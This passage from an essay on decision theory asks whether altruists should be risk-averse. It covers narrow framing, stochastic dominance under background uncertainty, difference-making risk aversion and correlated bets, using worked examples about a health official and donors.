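All these proofs assume that everyone agrees on the odds, as with a coin toss. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) drops that assumption for expected utility and finds that Rabin's absurd conclusions no longer follow. If we don't know what probabilities a person assigned to a bet she refused, we can infer only that she would also refuse bets that are unambiguously worse. Altruists rarely face bets with agreed odds, so we can't prove from a donor's refusals alone that her valuation is absurd. The derivation above, however, starts from whatever probabilities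 she holds and doesn't depend on her refusals.

### Judging a bet on its own

So far the official has judged the vaccination programme together with everything else in the world. She might object that nobody thinks like that, and that she is deciding only about the programme. Considered alone, an even chance of saving 1,000 people is frightening because it is also an even chance of saving no one. Economists call evaluating a risk in isolation *narrow framing*.

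People probably do judge small bets separately from the rest of their wealth. Mu and colleagues argue that nothing else can explain why people with large, fluctuating fortunes refuse small favourable bets, unless those people sometimes choose stochastically dominated options. In *Are Universal Preferences Possible?*, Safra and Segal similarly suggest that it may be too strong to assume that a person applies one set of preferences over final wealth to every choice.

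The trouble with a narrow frame is that the official's answer depends on which choices she judges together. Suppose she can save 300 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000. With r(p) = p², she values the gamble alone at 250 lives, so she takes the 300. If she faces the same choice in two districts, with independent results, and judges them together, she values the pair of gambles at 625 lives and the pair of certain options at 600. She therefore gambles in both, although the options in each district are the same as before. With a hundred districts, the safe options save 30,000 people and the gambles save about 50,000 on average, with roughly one chance in 60,000 of doing worse than the safe options. She would value the hundred gambles together at about 47,000 lives, but she would refuse every one if she judged the districts one at a time.

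Thoma and Weisberg quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who argued that an agent may choose where to stop evaluating outcomes, since she has to stop somewhere. They reply that she will care in other choices about the details she leaves out here, so his defence makes her ultimate values depend on the context. The details the official leaves out are other people's lives.

She could also take the background into account without merging it with the gamble. Standard theories assume that a person treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Freeman (2015), in *Calibration without reduction for non-expected utility*, drops this assumption and shows that caution about small stakes can then coexist with sensible choices about large ones, even for someone who faces background risk. The official would weight the gamble's results in one stage and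 the world's in another. With a straight u, the gamble is again worth 250, whichever stage comes first. But she now distinguishes between options that give the same chance of every total, depending on which uncertainty resolves in which stage. It is hard to see why someone who wants the world to contain as much good as possible would care about that difference, though a gambler might.

Practical limits are a better excuse for judging the programme alone. The official can't model the whole world every time she approves a budget, so she needs a shortcut. Thoma and Weisberg point out that the best one is to judge the programme alone by its expected value, because the full risk-weighted calculation nearly agrees with expected utility, and expected utility gives the same answer in a narrow frame as in a wide one. Judging it alone with risk weights gives 250 lives, half of what her own theory gives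 when she applies it in full.

She may still feel that 250 is closer to the truth. If so, she probably cares about something besides the total, such as whether she herself saves anyone.

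## Does background uncertainty force everyone to accept good small bets?

The official might accept neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory, or have no worked-out theory at all. Tarsney's argument still applies to her if she accepts a much weaker principle, that she shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated option.

Tarsney illustrates dominance with two tickets for one coin toss. The heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the tails ticket pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket pays nothing on heads, but it still dominates, because both tickets give the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of winning $2. To prefer the heads ticket, you would have to care which side of the coin paid you. Nearly every theory of rational choice, including expected utility theory and Buchak's, forbids choosing dominated options. The original version of prospect theory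 allowed it, and economists replaced that version largely for that reason.

On its own, the principle hardly restricts anyone. The official can choose to save 500 lives for certain over an even chance of saving a million, because the certain option gives her a better chance of saving at least one person. She can even prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The principle restricts her more once her uncertainty about the rest of the world is included.

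### Two lives or one death

Tarsney imagines a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with even odds of saving two lives or causing one death. No other moral consideration applies. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because the gamble gives a better chance of a gain but also a greater risk of a loss.

Now suppose there is also an uncertain background value W, with probability density f. If the agent does nothing, the total follows the curve f. If she gambles, the distribution of the total is the sum of two copies of that curve, each half as high. One copy is shifted two lives to the right, for the case where the gamble succeeds, and the other is shifted one life to the left, for the case where it fails.

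Take any level x that the total might reach. If W is less than two lives short of x, or exactly two, a success lifts the total to x or above. If W is at x or less than one life above it, a failure drops the total below x. So the gamble raises the chance of reaching x whenever

½·P(x − 2 ≤ W < x) > ½·P(x ≤ W < x + 1).

If this holds at every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing. The interval on the left is twice as wide, so the inequality can fail only where the density is much higher just above x than just below it. In a distribution with one peak, this can't happen to the right of the peak, where the density is falling. It could happen in the lower tail, among very bad worlds, where the density may rise steeply. The inequality holds everywhere if f never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of three lives.

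This condition is very mild. Suppose W follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every λ units from the centre in either direction. The gamble then dominates whenever λ exceeds about 2.1 lives.

The calculation for the risk-weighted official already relied on this effect. Its approximation is accurate as long as the density hardly changes over the range of the bet's payoffs.

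Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz independently proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) that whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background uncertainty makes it dominate. For any finite list of options, a single background can make each option dominate all those with lower expected value. No independent background can make an option with a lower expected value dominate one with a higher expected value. But the theorem shows only that a suitable background exists for given options, not that people's actual uncertainty is of that kind.

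### Tarsney's two theorems

Tarsney supplies conditions that we can check against a given background. Take two options X and Y, and let

Δ(x) = P(X ≥ x) − P(Y ≥ x)

be the difference in their chances of yielding at least x, leaving the background aside. Write Δ⁺ for the positive part of this difference and Δ⁻ for the size of the negative part. The area under Δ⁺ is the expected upside of choosing X over Y, the area under Δ⁻ is the expected downside, and the gap between the two areas is the difference in expected value. Finally, let *rate* be the largest ratio between the values of f at any two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs. The Sufficiency Theorem is

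∫Δ⁺(x) dx / ∫Δ⁻(x) dx > rate ⇒ W + X dominates W + Y.

X dominates if the ratio of its upside to its downside is greater than the factor by which the background density can change over the range of its payoffs. For the gamble with two lives and one death, the upside is 1, the downside is ½ and the range is three lives, so the gamble dominates if the density changes by less than a factor of two over that range, as before.

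Tarsney calls a background "large-tailed" if there is a limit to how fast f can change in proportion to its height. Stretching such a background sideways brings the rate closer and closer to 1, so every option with a higher expected value eventually dominates. The stretching needn't be extreme. If the interquartile range of W is ten times the range of the payoffs, the rate is about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and 1.22 for a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

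To show how little uncertainty the argument needs, Tarsney assumes an agent who is 95% sure of the total value of the world to within 500 lives either way, with her uncertainty modeled as a Laplace distribution with λ of about 167. She is offered a gamble that causes one death with probability one half, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. The gamble has positive expected value if p is above 0.25 and dominates doing nothing if p is above 0.25226, so even someone this well informed has almost no room for caution.

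The gap between favourable expected value and dominance is much wider when the gamble is a long shot. If success saves 2,000 lives, expected value favours the gamble once p is above 0.00025, but the gamble dominates only once p is above 0.0030, twelve times as high. This is because, for any level x far enough down the background's lower tail, the one-life interval just above x holds only 0.6% as much probability as everything below x. The gamble's downside pushes half of that interval below x, an amount equal to 0.3% of the probability already there. Success can at most lift every world that was below x above it, so the gamble can dominate only if success has a chance of at least 0.3%, however many lives it would save.

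The Necessity Theorem generalizes this limit:

W + X dominates W + Y ⇒ maxₓ Δ(x) > maxₓ ∫Δ⁻(x − w)·f(w) dw.

The left side is the most that X adds to the chance of any particular payoff, and the right side is the most that its downside takes away from the chance of any particular total. For the long shot, the left side is p and the right side is about 0.0015, so the theorem rules out dominance when p is below about 0.0015. The exact threshold is twice as high. If the background is more spread out, the right side shrinks and the agent must accept bets with a smaller chance of winning.

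A heavier-tailed Cauchy background with the same 95% interval raises the thresholds to about 0.2597 for the two-life prize and 0.0095 for the 2,000-life prize. Dominance therefore comes close to expected value for ordinary bets, but it leaves more freedom when a bet's value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, and it can fail altogether when the stakes are large relative to the background uncertainty.

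### How much uncertainty is enough?

Mu and colleagues start with a particular gamble and calculate how uncertain someone's wealth must be before she has to accept it, assuming only that she avoids dominated options.

Their condition compares two numbers. The *riskiness* of a bet, an index from Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano, is the positive number R that solves

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

For a bet with a slight edge, R is roughly the average squared payoff divided by twice the average payoff, so a bet becomes riskier as its stakes grow or its edge shrinks. A coin toss that loses $10 or wins $11 has a riskiness of about $110. The *exponential size* of the background, S, measures how gently its density rises from the worst outcomes upward. If f′ is the slope of the density, then

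S = 1 / (the largest value of f′(a)/f(a)).

For a Laplace distribution, S is λ. By the theorem, accepting any bet with positive expected value is dominant if R ≤ S.

Let F(a) be the probability that W is at most a. Accepting the bet is dominant if it never raises the chance of ending up at or below any level a, which means that E[F(a − X)] ≤ F(a) for all a. The proof treats F as a utility function. The inequality holds exactly when someone with utility F would, at every level of wealth, refuse the bet with its gains and losses reversed. Someone with utility e^(a/S), who likes risk to the same degree at every level, refuses the reversed bet exactly when R ≤ S. Because f′/f never exceeds 1/S, the person with utility F is no fonder of risk at any level, so she too refuses when R ≤ S. Mu and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved.

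They then work out how large the standard deviation of a person's wealth must be for various even-odds bets. In the last column, her wealth averages $100,000 and can't fall below zero.

| Bet | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $11 or lose $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| Win $110 or lose $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| Win $1,100 or lose $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

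They estimate that someone with $100,000 in an American index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. The one-day uncertainty is enough to force her to accept the $11 bet if it follows either of the first two shapes. The one-year uncertainty is enough to force her to accept the $110 bet under any of the three.

The same theorem applies to the official's choice between saving 500 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 1,001. Relative to the certain 500, the gamble loses 500 lives or gains 501, and its riskiness is about 250,000 lives. A Laplace background with a standard deviation of about 354,000 lives is enough to make the gamble dominant. Tarsney thinks the interquartile range of our uncertainty about total value must be at least on the order of a billion lives, mainly because we know so little about how many beings the universe contains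 and how well they live. The official doesn't have to describe all of that uncertainty. She needs only one independent part of W that is uncertain enough, because further independent uncertainty never undoes dominance.

### Who can still refuse?

The theorem requires that the bet be independent of the background, that every sufficiently low level of wealth be possible, and that the lower tail be thick. If one of these conditions fails, some people who respect dominance can refuse good small bets.

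Suppose again that W is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12 billion lives. The gamble then doesn't dominate the certain 500, because the total could fall below 4 billion plus 500 only if the official gambles. Someone who cared overwhelmingly about the small probability of that outcome could refuse the gamble without choosing a dominated option.

A thin lower tail, such as that of a bell curve, leaves a similar gap. Consider a person with the exponential valuation u(W) = −e^(−W/c), who is equally cautious at every level of wealth. Neither her wealth nor an independent bell-curve background of any width affects which bets she accepts, so she still refuses any bet she would refuse on its own. A thick-tailed background can nevertheless force her to accept. Mu and colleagues explain that her expected utility under such a background is minus infinity whether she accepts or not. Her theory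 then no longer ranks the options, which leaves only dominance to guide her, and this is part of the reason the theorem can require her to accept.

The shape of the tail may matter little in practice. Suppose the official is certain that W follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a billion lives. The gamble on 1,001 lives then improves her chance of reaching every level of total value except those about 4,000 standard deviations or more below the average. If she refused, it would have to be entirely because of those worlds. She probably shouldn't be certain of the bell curve, either. If she assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a Laplace distribution with λ equal to a billion lives, the exponential size of the mixture is about 180 million lives, some 700 times the riskiness of the gamble.

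Tarsney makes the same point more generally. A mixture of distributions takes its tails from the one with the heaviest tails, so a little doubt about which distribution is right is enough to produce heavy tails. To have thin tails, a person must distinguish more and more confidently between nearly identical hypotheses about very distant possibilities, without evidence that separates them.

The thick tail is unnecessary if losses have a floor. A person who can go bankrupt doesn't care how far below zero her wealth would otherwise have fallen, and Mu and colleagues show that she must accept any favourable bet if it is scaled down far enough. But a world can contain more suffering than happiness, so total value has no obvious floor and an altruist has to rely on the thick tail.

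### A long series of choices

Zhao reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the rest of the world. The argument starts from Samuelson's puzzle about people who refuse one favourable bet but accept a long series of them. These choices are inconsistent if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth.

Stephen Ross and others later showed what happens without that assumption. Suppose an expected utility maximizer faces a series of independent bets, each with a positive expected value. If the series is long enough, she accepts the whole of it, provided that

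U(x)·e^(ax) → 0 as x → −∞, for every a > 0.

This means her valuation falls more slowly than any exponential curve as things get worse. The average gain from a series of similar bets grows in proportion to their number, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the chance of an overall loss shrinks faster than the badness she assigns to that loss can grow. Samuelson's imagined person breaks this condition because, as in Rabin's calculation, refusing the bet at every level of wealth makes each lost sum count for more than the last by at least a constant factor, which is exponential growth.

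In Zhao's main example, an official facing an outbreak must choose between a plan that will save exactly 400 people and one with an even chance of saving 1,000 or nobody. Many people would choose the safe plan. But over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky plan saves 50,000 people on average against 40,000, and it has only about a 2.8% chance of doing no better. A risk-averse person needn't be persuaded by that small percentage, because she gives bad results more weight than their probability. Zhao therefore relies on the formal result, which takes risk aversion into account. The result doesn't require the bets to be identical, but no single decision may have stakes that swamp all the others.

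A preference about the whole series doesn't tell the official what to do in one outbreak. If she knows she would play safe in the last outbreak, she may prefer to play safe in the second-to-last one too, and so on back to the first, so she ends up with a series she likes less than one she could have had. Zhao therefore recommends *resolute choice*, a principle defended by Edward McClennen, under which she picks the best plan for the whole series and follows it even when she would choose differently in a single case. A parallel argument covers many people who each face one such decision. They would all prefer that everyone gamble on the better odds, so anyone who plays safe is making an exception for herself.

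A drawback of these steps is that resolute choice can require a 30-year-old official and one about to retire to act differently in identical outbreaks, because only the younger one has a long series of decisions ahead of her. Zhao accepts this and compares it to the way a past promise can change what someone ought to do now.

Someone who cares about total value can avoid the problem. She can treat every other choice that she or anyone else will make as part of the background, as long as it is independent of this one. The retiring official is just as uncertain about that background as the younger one, and neither needs to commit to a plan. Tarsney warns that a finite series of limited bets can't produce a thick tail by itself, although it widens a tail that is already thick. Zhao's argument has its own advantage, since it can also persuade someone who counts only the good her own choices do,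 if she has enough choices to make.

### Should unrelated matters affect what we ought to do?

It is strange that the official's duty to gamble should depend on her uncertainty about distant galaxies. Tarsney states this objection most sharply when he says that whether a person must take a risky action in a life-or-death situation can depend on how unsure they are about beings they will never meet and can never affect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* compares this to letting our decisions depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

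In reply, Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, who has one choice to make in his life. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then gives him a magic box that will later add or subtract a random number of happy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with λ equal to 10,000. The certain option was appealing because it guaranteed him 100 happy years, and the box removes that guarantee. The gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 happy years, or at least any other total. It seems clear that he should gamble. Tarsney argues that an altruist who wants the world to contain as much welfare as possible is in the same position, because she is uncertain how much welfare the rest of the universe contains.

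The analogy is convincing for someone who accepts premise 1. For others it has a gap, because Methuselah receives whatever the box adds, while distant strangers receive the good and bad in the official's background. Someone who thinks the 500 people in front of her have a special claim to a guarantee could say that the box does not affect what they are owed.

The objection also causes trouble for the people most likely to raise it. If the official insists, within expected utility theory, that independent background uncertainty must never affect her choices, and she doesn't favour risk, then her valuation must be either a straight line or an exponential curve. If it is a straight line, she is risk neutral and takes the gamble on 1,001 lives. If it is an exponential curve just sharp enough to make her refuse, then, scaling up an example of Zhao's, she would accept the certain loss of 17 million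 lives to avoid one chance in 10³⁰ of losing 35 million.

Another criticism in the same discussion is that judging total welfare only by dominance can permit an option that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose a coin toss gives Ben one unit of welfare on heads and nothing on tails, whatever we do. We can give Ann either one unit on heads or half a unit on tails. The first option is plainly better for her and makes no difference to Ben. But its total is two on heads and zero on tails, while the second option's total is one on heads and a half on tails. Neither total dominates, so dominance alone permits the second option. This counts against Tarsney's bolder proposal that an option is rational whenever nothing dominates it, but not against the claim that we shouldn't choose dominated options. The example also breaks the independence condition, since Ann's welfare and Ben's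 depend on the same coin.

The argument is also hard to avoid for people who care about more than total welfare. Suppose someone also values keeping promises and being a good friend. If she can add these considerations to the value of the world on a single scale, they become part of the payoffs of her options, and her uncertainty about everything else is as large as before. Tarsney argues that if this background uncertainty has a spread of a billion lives, she could ignore it only if she gave an ordinary promise a weight of nearly that order. Even someone who cares only about her own village is usually much less sure how its people will fare than she is about the effects of any everyday decision. But her background uncertainty is far smaller, so a gamble with the village's only well, which would be a small bet for the health official, could be a very large one for her.

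## What if an altruist cares about the difference she herself makes?

Every result so far depends on premise 1 of the smallness argument, that the altruist cares about the total amount of good in the world. Suppose instead that she cares only about X, the good her own choice adds.

Suppose a donor can either save ten people for certain or fund a long shot with a 1% chance of saving many more, and she values lives by the square root of their number. If she applies the square root to all 8 billion lives in the world, she prefers the long shot as soon as it could save 1,001 people, because the risk lowers its value by less than a millionth of a life. If she applies it only to the lives she saves herself, the certain option scores √10, about 3.16, and the long shot on 1,001 lives scores 0.01 × √1,001, about 0.32. The long shot would have to save 100,000 people for the two options to score the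 same.

Smaller stakes don't make her less risk-averse. If both options were a thousand times smaller, she would still want a prize 10,000 times as large as the certain benefit. A curve that starts less steeply than the square root would be nearly straight for small enough stakes. But the stakes would have to be small compared with the scale on which her own curve bends, and the size of the rest of the world would be irrelevant. She is like the person in the economists' dispute who values income rather than final wealth.

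Risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself is called *difference-making risk aversion*, and Greaves and colleagues think it is common among donors. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is considering two charities, one that distributes bed nets against malaria and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good, and he expects slightly more from the bed nets. If the two uncertainties are independent, his chance of achieving nothing is 50% if he gives everything to one charity and 25% if he splits the money. If $1,000 has an impact of about 1 at either charity when it works, the square root of his impact, which is one risk-averse way to value it, averages about 0.60 if he splits and 0.50 if he doesn't. Risk aversion about the total amount of good would not give him this reason to split.

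In another example, Evie believes that reducing the risk of human extinction has by far the highest expected value, but her $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. She is tempted to fund global health instead. Risk aversion about the total value in the world doesn't clearly support that choice, and it could even strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

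### Making a difference without caution

Greaves and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) ask whether wishing to make a difference is compatible with pure benevolence, which means preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. They don't object to every such wish.

Caring about the difference you make clearly isn't altruistic if making a difference means being the person who does the helping. Jacinta and Abdullah both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. A better measure compares how good the outcome is if she acts with how good it is if she does nothing. By that measure, she does worse by jumping in than by leaving the rescue to Abdullah.

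Even this measure can produce odd wishes. Suppose Jon is about to rescue people trapped by a landslide. If it was severe, it trapped 20 people and he can save six of them. If it was mild, it trapped three and he can save two. If he always prefers to make a bigger difference, he should hope that it was severe, even though 14 people would then die instead of one. But he can't choose how bad the landslide was, so this wish doesn't affect what he does.

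Someone who maximizes the *expected* difference she makes will act exactly like someone who maximizes expected total good, because the two quantities differ only by the good that would have happened anyway. The conflict with benevolence becomes serious when she is also risk-averse about the difference she makes.

### Preferring a worse prospect for the world

Greaves and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The numbers below are the total value of the world, and x is a small positive amount.

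| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Without the donor's help, the world will contain 10 units of value if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is positive. If she maximizes the expected square root of the difference she makes, she values A at √10 and B at half of √(20 + x), so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 20 + x, so B stochastically dominates A. With x = 19, she prefers an even chance of 10 or 20 to an even chance of 10 or 39. Any other kind of risk aversion about one's own difference also favors A when x is small enough, provided that her preferences don't jump suddenly as values change.

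In the example, the same coin decides both how good the world is and whether her option succeeds, but the problem also arises without that link. The health official's gamble on 1,001 lives is independent of everything else, yet against a thick-tailed background she also chooses a dominated option if she takes the certain 500 to be sure of saving somebody. Mu and colleagues conclude that, with enough background risk, anyone who refuses small favourable gambles must either violate dominance or ignore the background. The difference-maker ignores it, so she never chooses an option that is dominated in terms of her *own* impact, but she can still choose one that is dominated in total value.

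This argument is stronger against Mustafa than against Evie. If the background follows a Laplace distribution with λ equal to a billion lives, a tiny chance of an enormous gain can dominate saving one life for certain only when that chance is greater than about one in a billion. Evie's chance is a million billion times smaller, so she can prefer global health without choosing a dominated option.

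### Two cautious rescuers

Greaves and colleagues' other main argument concerns people who act at the same time. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two people but does a little harm. The risky project has an even chance of saving four people or nobody, and if both men choose it, exactly one will succeed.

If each man values the difference he makes at its square root, he prefers the safe project as long as its harm is equivalent to less than one life. Suppose the harm is equivalent to 0.9 of a life. Each then chooses the safe project, whatever he expects the other to do, and together they achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives.

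Well-meaning people can get bad results together for other reasons. For example, two friends who want to have lunch together but can't phone each other may go to different restaurants. Greaves and colleagues reply that such cases can be blamed on false beliefs, a lack of communication, or different estimates of the probabilities. If people share the same probabilities, value outcomes in the same way, and maximize expected value, nobody wants to abandon the best joint plan. None of those explanations applies to Rio and Renzo, so the problem must be what they want.

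Greaves and colleagues don't claim that this argument is conclusive. Two people who both care about the total, but with different degrees of caution, can also end up with a result that is certainly worse than another they could have reached. Perhaps one of them isn't purely benevolent, or perhaps the problem should be defined to exclude such cases. In a talk on the paper, Greaves and colleagues also acknowledge that neither Rio nor Renzo can make both of them act differently, so a sceptic may deny that either has failed in benevolence. The coin-toss argument avoids this reply because it involves only one person.

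Rio and Renzo could solve their problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. But it is hard to see why the group should stop at two, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence. A single donor has to decide which of her own acts to count together, as the health official did with her districts. If she applies the square root to everything she achieves in her life, and she has already saved 1,000 people, the long shot needs to save only about 1,250 people to match the certain ten, rather than 100,000. The more she counts, the closer the required number gets to the 1,001 that was enough for the donor who cared about the whole world.

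### When nobody knows the odds

Some donors prefer charities backed by good evidence because they dislike not knowing the odds, an attitude economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Researchers can test bed nets in randomized trials, but they have to guess how much a gift reduces the risk of extinction.

Greaves and colleagues point out that this reasoning, too, is usually about the donor's own impact. The chance of human extinction is already extremely unclear, and there is no particular reason to think that her gift makes it more unclear. In their example, Catalina can build relationships with two parties before an election, and afterwards she can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to how well she knows the winners. If she is cautious about her own impact, she should befriend both parties. But if she is cautious about the nation's welfare, she should befriend only the party whose victory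 would be worse for the country, since her help would be most valuable then.

Rio and Renzo's problem also has a counterpart here. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn from each. Bussaba wins if the ball from the urn she chooses is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves ten people, and a win on the unknown urn saves the equivalent of 10.5. Suppose each woman thinks her chance on the unknown urn is between 40% and 60% and plans for the worst. She then values that urn at 4.2 lives and the known urn at five, so both choose the known urn and save ten people. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would have won, saving the equivalent of 10.5 people for certain.

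The dominance argument against risk aversion doesn't carry over to ambiguity aversion. When the odds are unclear, an outcome may have no single probability, and on reasonable definitions of dominance, an altruist who is ambiguity-averse about the difference she makes need never choose a dominated option. In the talk, Greaves and colleagues therefore suggest that ambiguity aversion may be easier to defend than risk aversion.

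### Reasons for caring about one's own part

None of this proves that difference-making preferences are wrong. Greaves and colleagues claim only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, and they leave open that things other than benevolence matter morally. They suggest that many donors want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who helps save children from malaria has done something significant, but if she gives the same money to prevent extinction and it changes nothing, as is almost certain, there is a sense in which her sacrifice was for nothing.

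Greaves and colleagues doubt that this defence is stable. They argue that people usually adopt these preferences because they are trying to be benevolent, and that someone who learns the two conflict should find it more meaningful to be benevolent. This is a good reply to a donor who became cautious without meaning to, because she was used to thinking about her own impact. It is less effective against someone who values having actually helped people and never equated this with making the world better.

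She might also appeal to integrity, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did. In his example, Jim can save several captives by shooting one of them himself. Most philosophers think he should shoot, but many also think he has strong moral reasons not to, because the killing would be his own act. Greaves and colleagues think a similar defence of difference-making is harder to make, since Jim's reluctance isn't meant to be benevolent.

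Responsibility may give her another reason. If two people drive home drunk and only one hits a child, most of us blame that driver more, although both took the same risk. If credit for good results works the same way, it makes sense for her to care whether her efforts succeed, although her getting credit does not help the people she might have saved.

Caring only about one's own difference also has a theoretical advantage. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that refusing to prefer tiny chances of enormous value makes one's judgments depend on remote events that nobody can now affect. A donor who looks only at her own impact can refuse such long shots without this dependence. But she also ignores the rest of the world when it does matter, as in the coin toss, where option B does good only when the world would otherwise be worst.

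### Repaired versions

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to this kind of caution but finds its standard form unattractive for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences. The standard form picks a default option D, usually doing nothing, and chooses the option A with the highest E[u(A − D)], where u is concave. This gives inaction a special status that the consequences alone don't justify.

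Risk aversion about the difference she makes can also lead to paralysis. Suppose a tornado is 50% likely whether or not she acts, but acting and doing nothing would lead to one in different circumstances. If she acts, she has a 50% chance of causing a tornado and a 50% chance of preventing one. A concave u gives more weight to the harm, so she should do nothing, even though that makes a tornado no less likely. Almost any act might have unforeseen effects like these. Someone who treats her current plans as the default will be similarly reluctant to change them.

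If we replace the concave curve with an S-shaped one that flattens for large losses as well as large gains, the tornado she causes and the tornado she prevents cancel out. But she still chooses the dominated option in the coin toss when x is small, because no option there makes things worse than doing nothing, and the S-shaped curve is still concave over gains.

Another repair is to drop the fixed default and either compare each option with a random choice among all of them or use every option as the default in turn. Whether she prefers A to B can then depend on whether a third option is available. St Jules also shows that using every option as the default can make her bolder than a risk-neutral person. Suppose she can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. When the long shot is the default, the certain option is almost always one life better, but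 once in a million times it is 999,999 lives worse, and a concave u magnifies that loss. With u(X) = 1 − e^(−X/100,000), each option has negative expected utility when the other is the default, but the certain option's is about 2,400 times as far below zero, so she takes the long shot.

*Statewise sorting* is the repair that does remove dominated choices. The altruist lists each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options rank by rank. In the coin toss, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A improves on doing nothing by 10 at both ranks, while B improves on it by 10 and 10 + x, so she chooses B. St Jules notes two drawbacks. The sorted differences are no longer the differences the altruist would make in any actual state of the world, and the welfare of beings she can't affect matters to her choice again.

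Once that welfare matters again, the smallness argument applies again. If the health official sorts the possible totals with and without her gamble on 1,000 lives, the two lists differ by about 500 lives at almost every rank, for the same reason that her risk weights averaged out when W was very uncertain. Her concave u then has almost no spread to penalize, so she ranks small independent bets by expected value. She could leave out everyone she can't affect before sorting, but she would then go back to choosing options that are dominated in total value.

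The smallness argument assumes that a donor cares about the total, so it can't show that she should. If she does care about it, she should fund the long shot once it could save 1,001 people. If she would rather be sure of having saved ten people herself, she can refuse the long shot until it could save 100,000 without contradicting herself, as long as she doesn't claim to be choosing what is best for the world.

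## What happens when a small bet rises and falls with everything else?

An altruist who cares only about total good can still go wrong by ranking small bets on expected value, because some bets tend to succeed when everything else goes well, and others when everything else goes badly. Either kind of *correlated bet* violates premise 3 of the smallness argument, which assumes independence, and making the bet smaller doesn't repair the argument.

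### A correction that doesn't shrink

Suppose the health official can fund one of two vaccination programmes, each with an even chance of saving 1,000 people. The first relies on refrigerated warehouses, which work only if the region stays peaceful and prosperous. The second is an emergency stockpile, which saves lives only if the ordinary supply of vaccines collapses. The expected value of each is 500 lives.

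For independent bets, the value of a small bet X was close to E[u′(W)]·E[X], a constant times the expected value. Without independence, another term appears:

E[u′(W)·X] = E[u′(W)]·E[X] + Cov(u′(W), X).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A concave valuation is steepest in bad worlds, so the covariance is negative for the warehouses and positive for the stockpile.

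If the official makes a programme a thousand times smaller, both terms on the right fall to a thousandth of their size. The risk penalty for an independent bet depends on the squared payoff, so it would fall to a millionth. She can therefore ignore a bet's own riskiness if the bet is small enough, but its correlation with the rest of the world matters as much, in proportion to its size, for a gift of ten dollars as for a gift of ten million.

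Suppose the official's valuation is logarithmic and background value W is either 1 or 2, with equal chances, where one unit is 4 billion lives. The slope of a logarithm is 1/W, so an extra life has a weight of 1 in the poor world and ½ in the rich one. A life saved for certain therefore has an average weight of ¾. Suppose also that the warehouses and the stockpile would each save 1,000 lives, but the warehouses work only in the rich world and the stockpile only in the poor one. The warehouses score ½ × ½ × 1,000 = 250, which equals 333 certain lives after dividing by ¾. The stockpile scores ½ × 1 × 1,000 = 500, or 667 certain lives.

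If a coin toss unrelated to the state of the world decided whether 1,000 people were saved, it would be worth about 0.00003 of a life less than saving 500 people for certain. The warehouses would have to save 1,500 people to be worth that much. If both programmes were a hundred times smaller, the warehouses would be worth 3.3 lives and the stockpile 6.7.

The size of the correction depends on how different the possible worlds are, how curved the valuation is and how closely the bet tracks the world. If the rich world were only 1% better than the poor one, the warehouses would be worth about 497.5 lives. With a relative risk aversion of 3 rather than 1, they would be worth only 111. If they had a 60% chance of working in the rich world and a 40% chance in the poor one, the logarithmic official would value them at 467. If both worlds also contained another 100 billion lives' worth of good elsewhere,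 she would give lives saved in each nearly equal weight and value the original warehouses at 491. Someone with a linear valuation gives lives the same weight in every world, and so values both programmes at 500 in all these cases.

### Ranks and correlated bets

The official who disliked risk itself valued an independent gamble on 1,000 lives at almost 500 only because its successes were spread evenly over good and bad worlds. In general, a small bet is worth about

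E[X] + Cov(r′(G(W)), X)

to her, where G(W) is the probability of a world at least as good as W. With r(p) = p², the weight r′ again runs from almost 2 in the very worst worlds to almost 0 in the very best.

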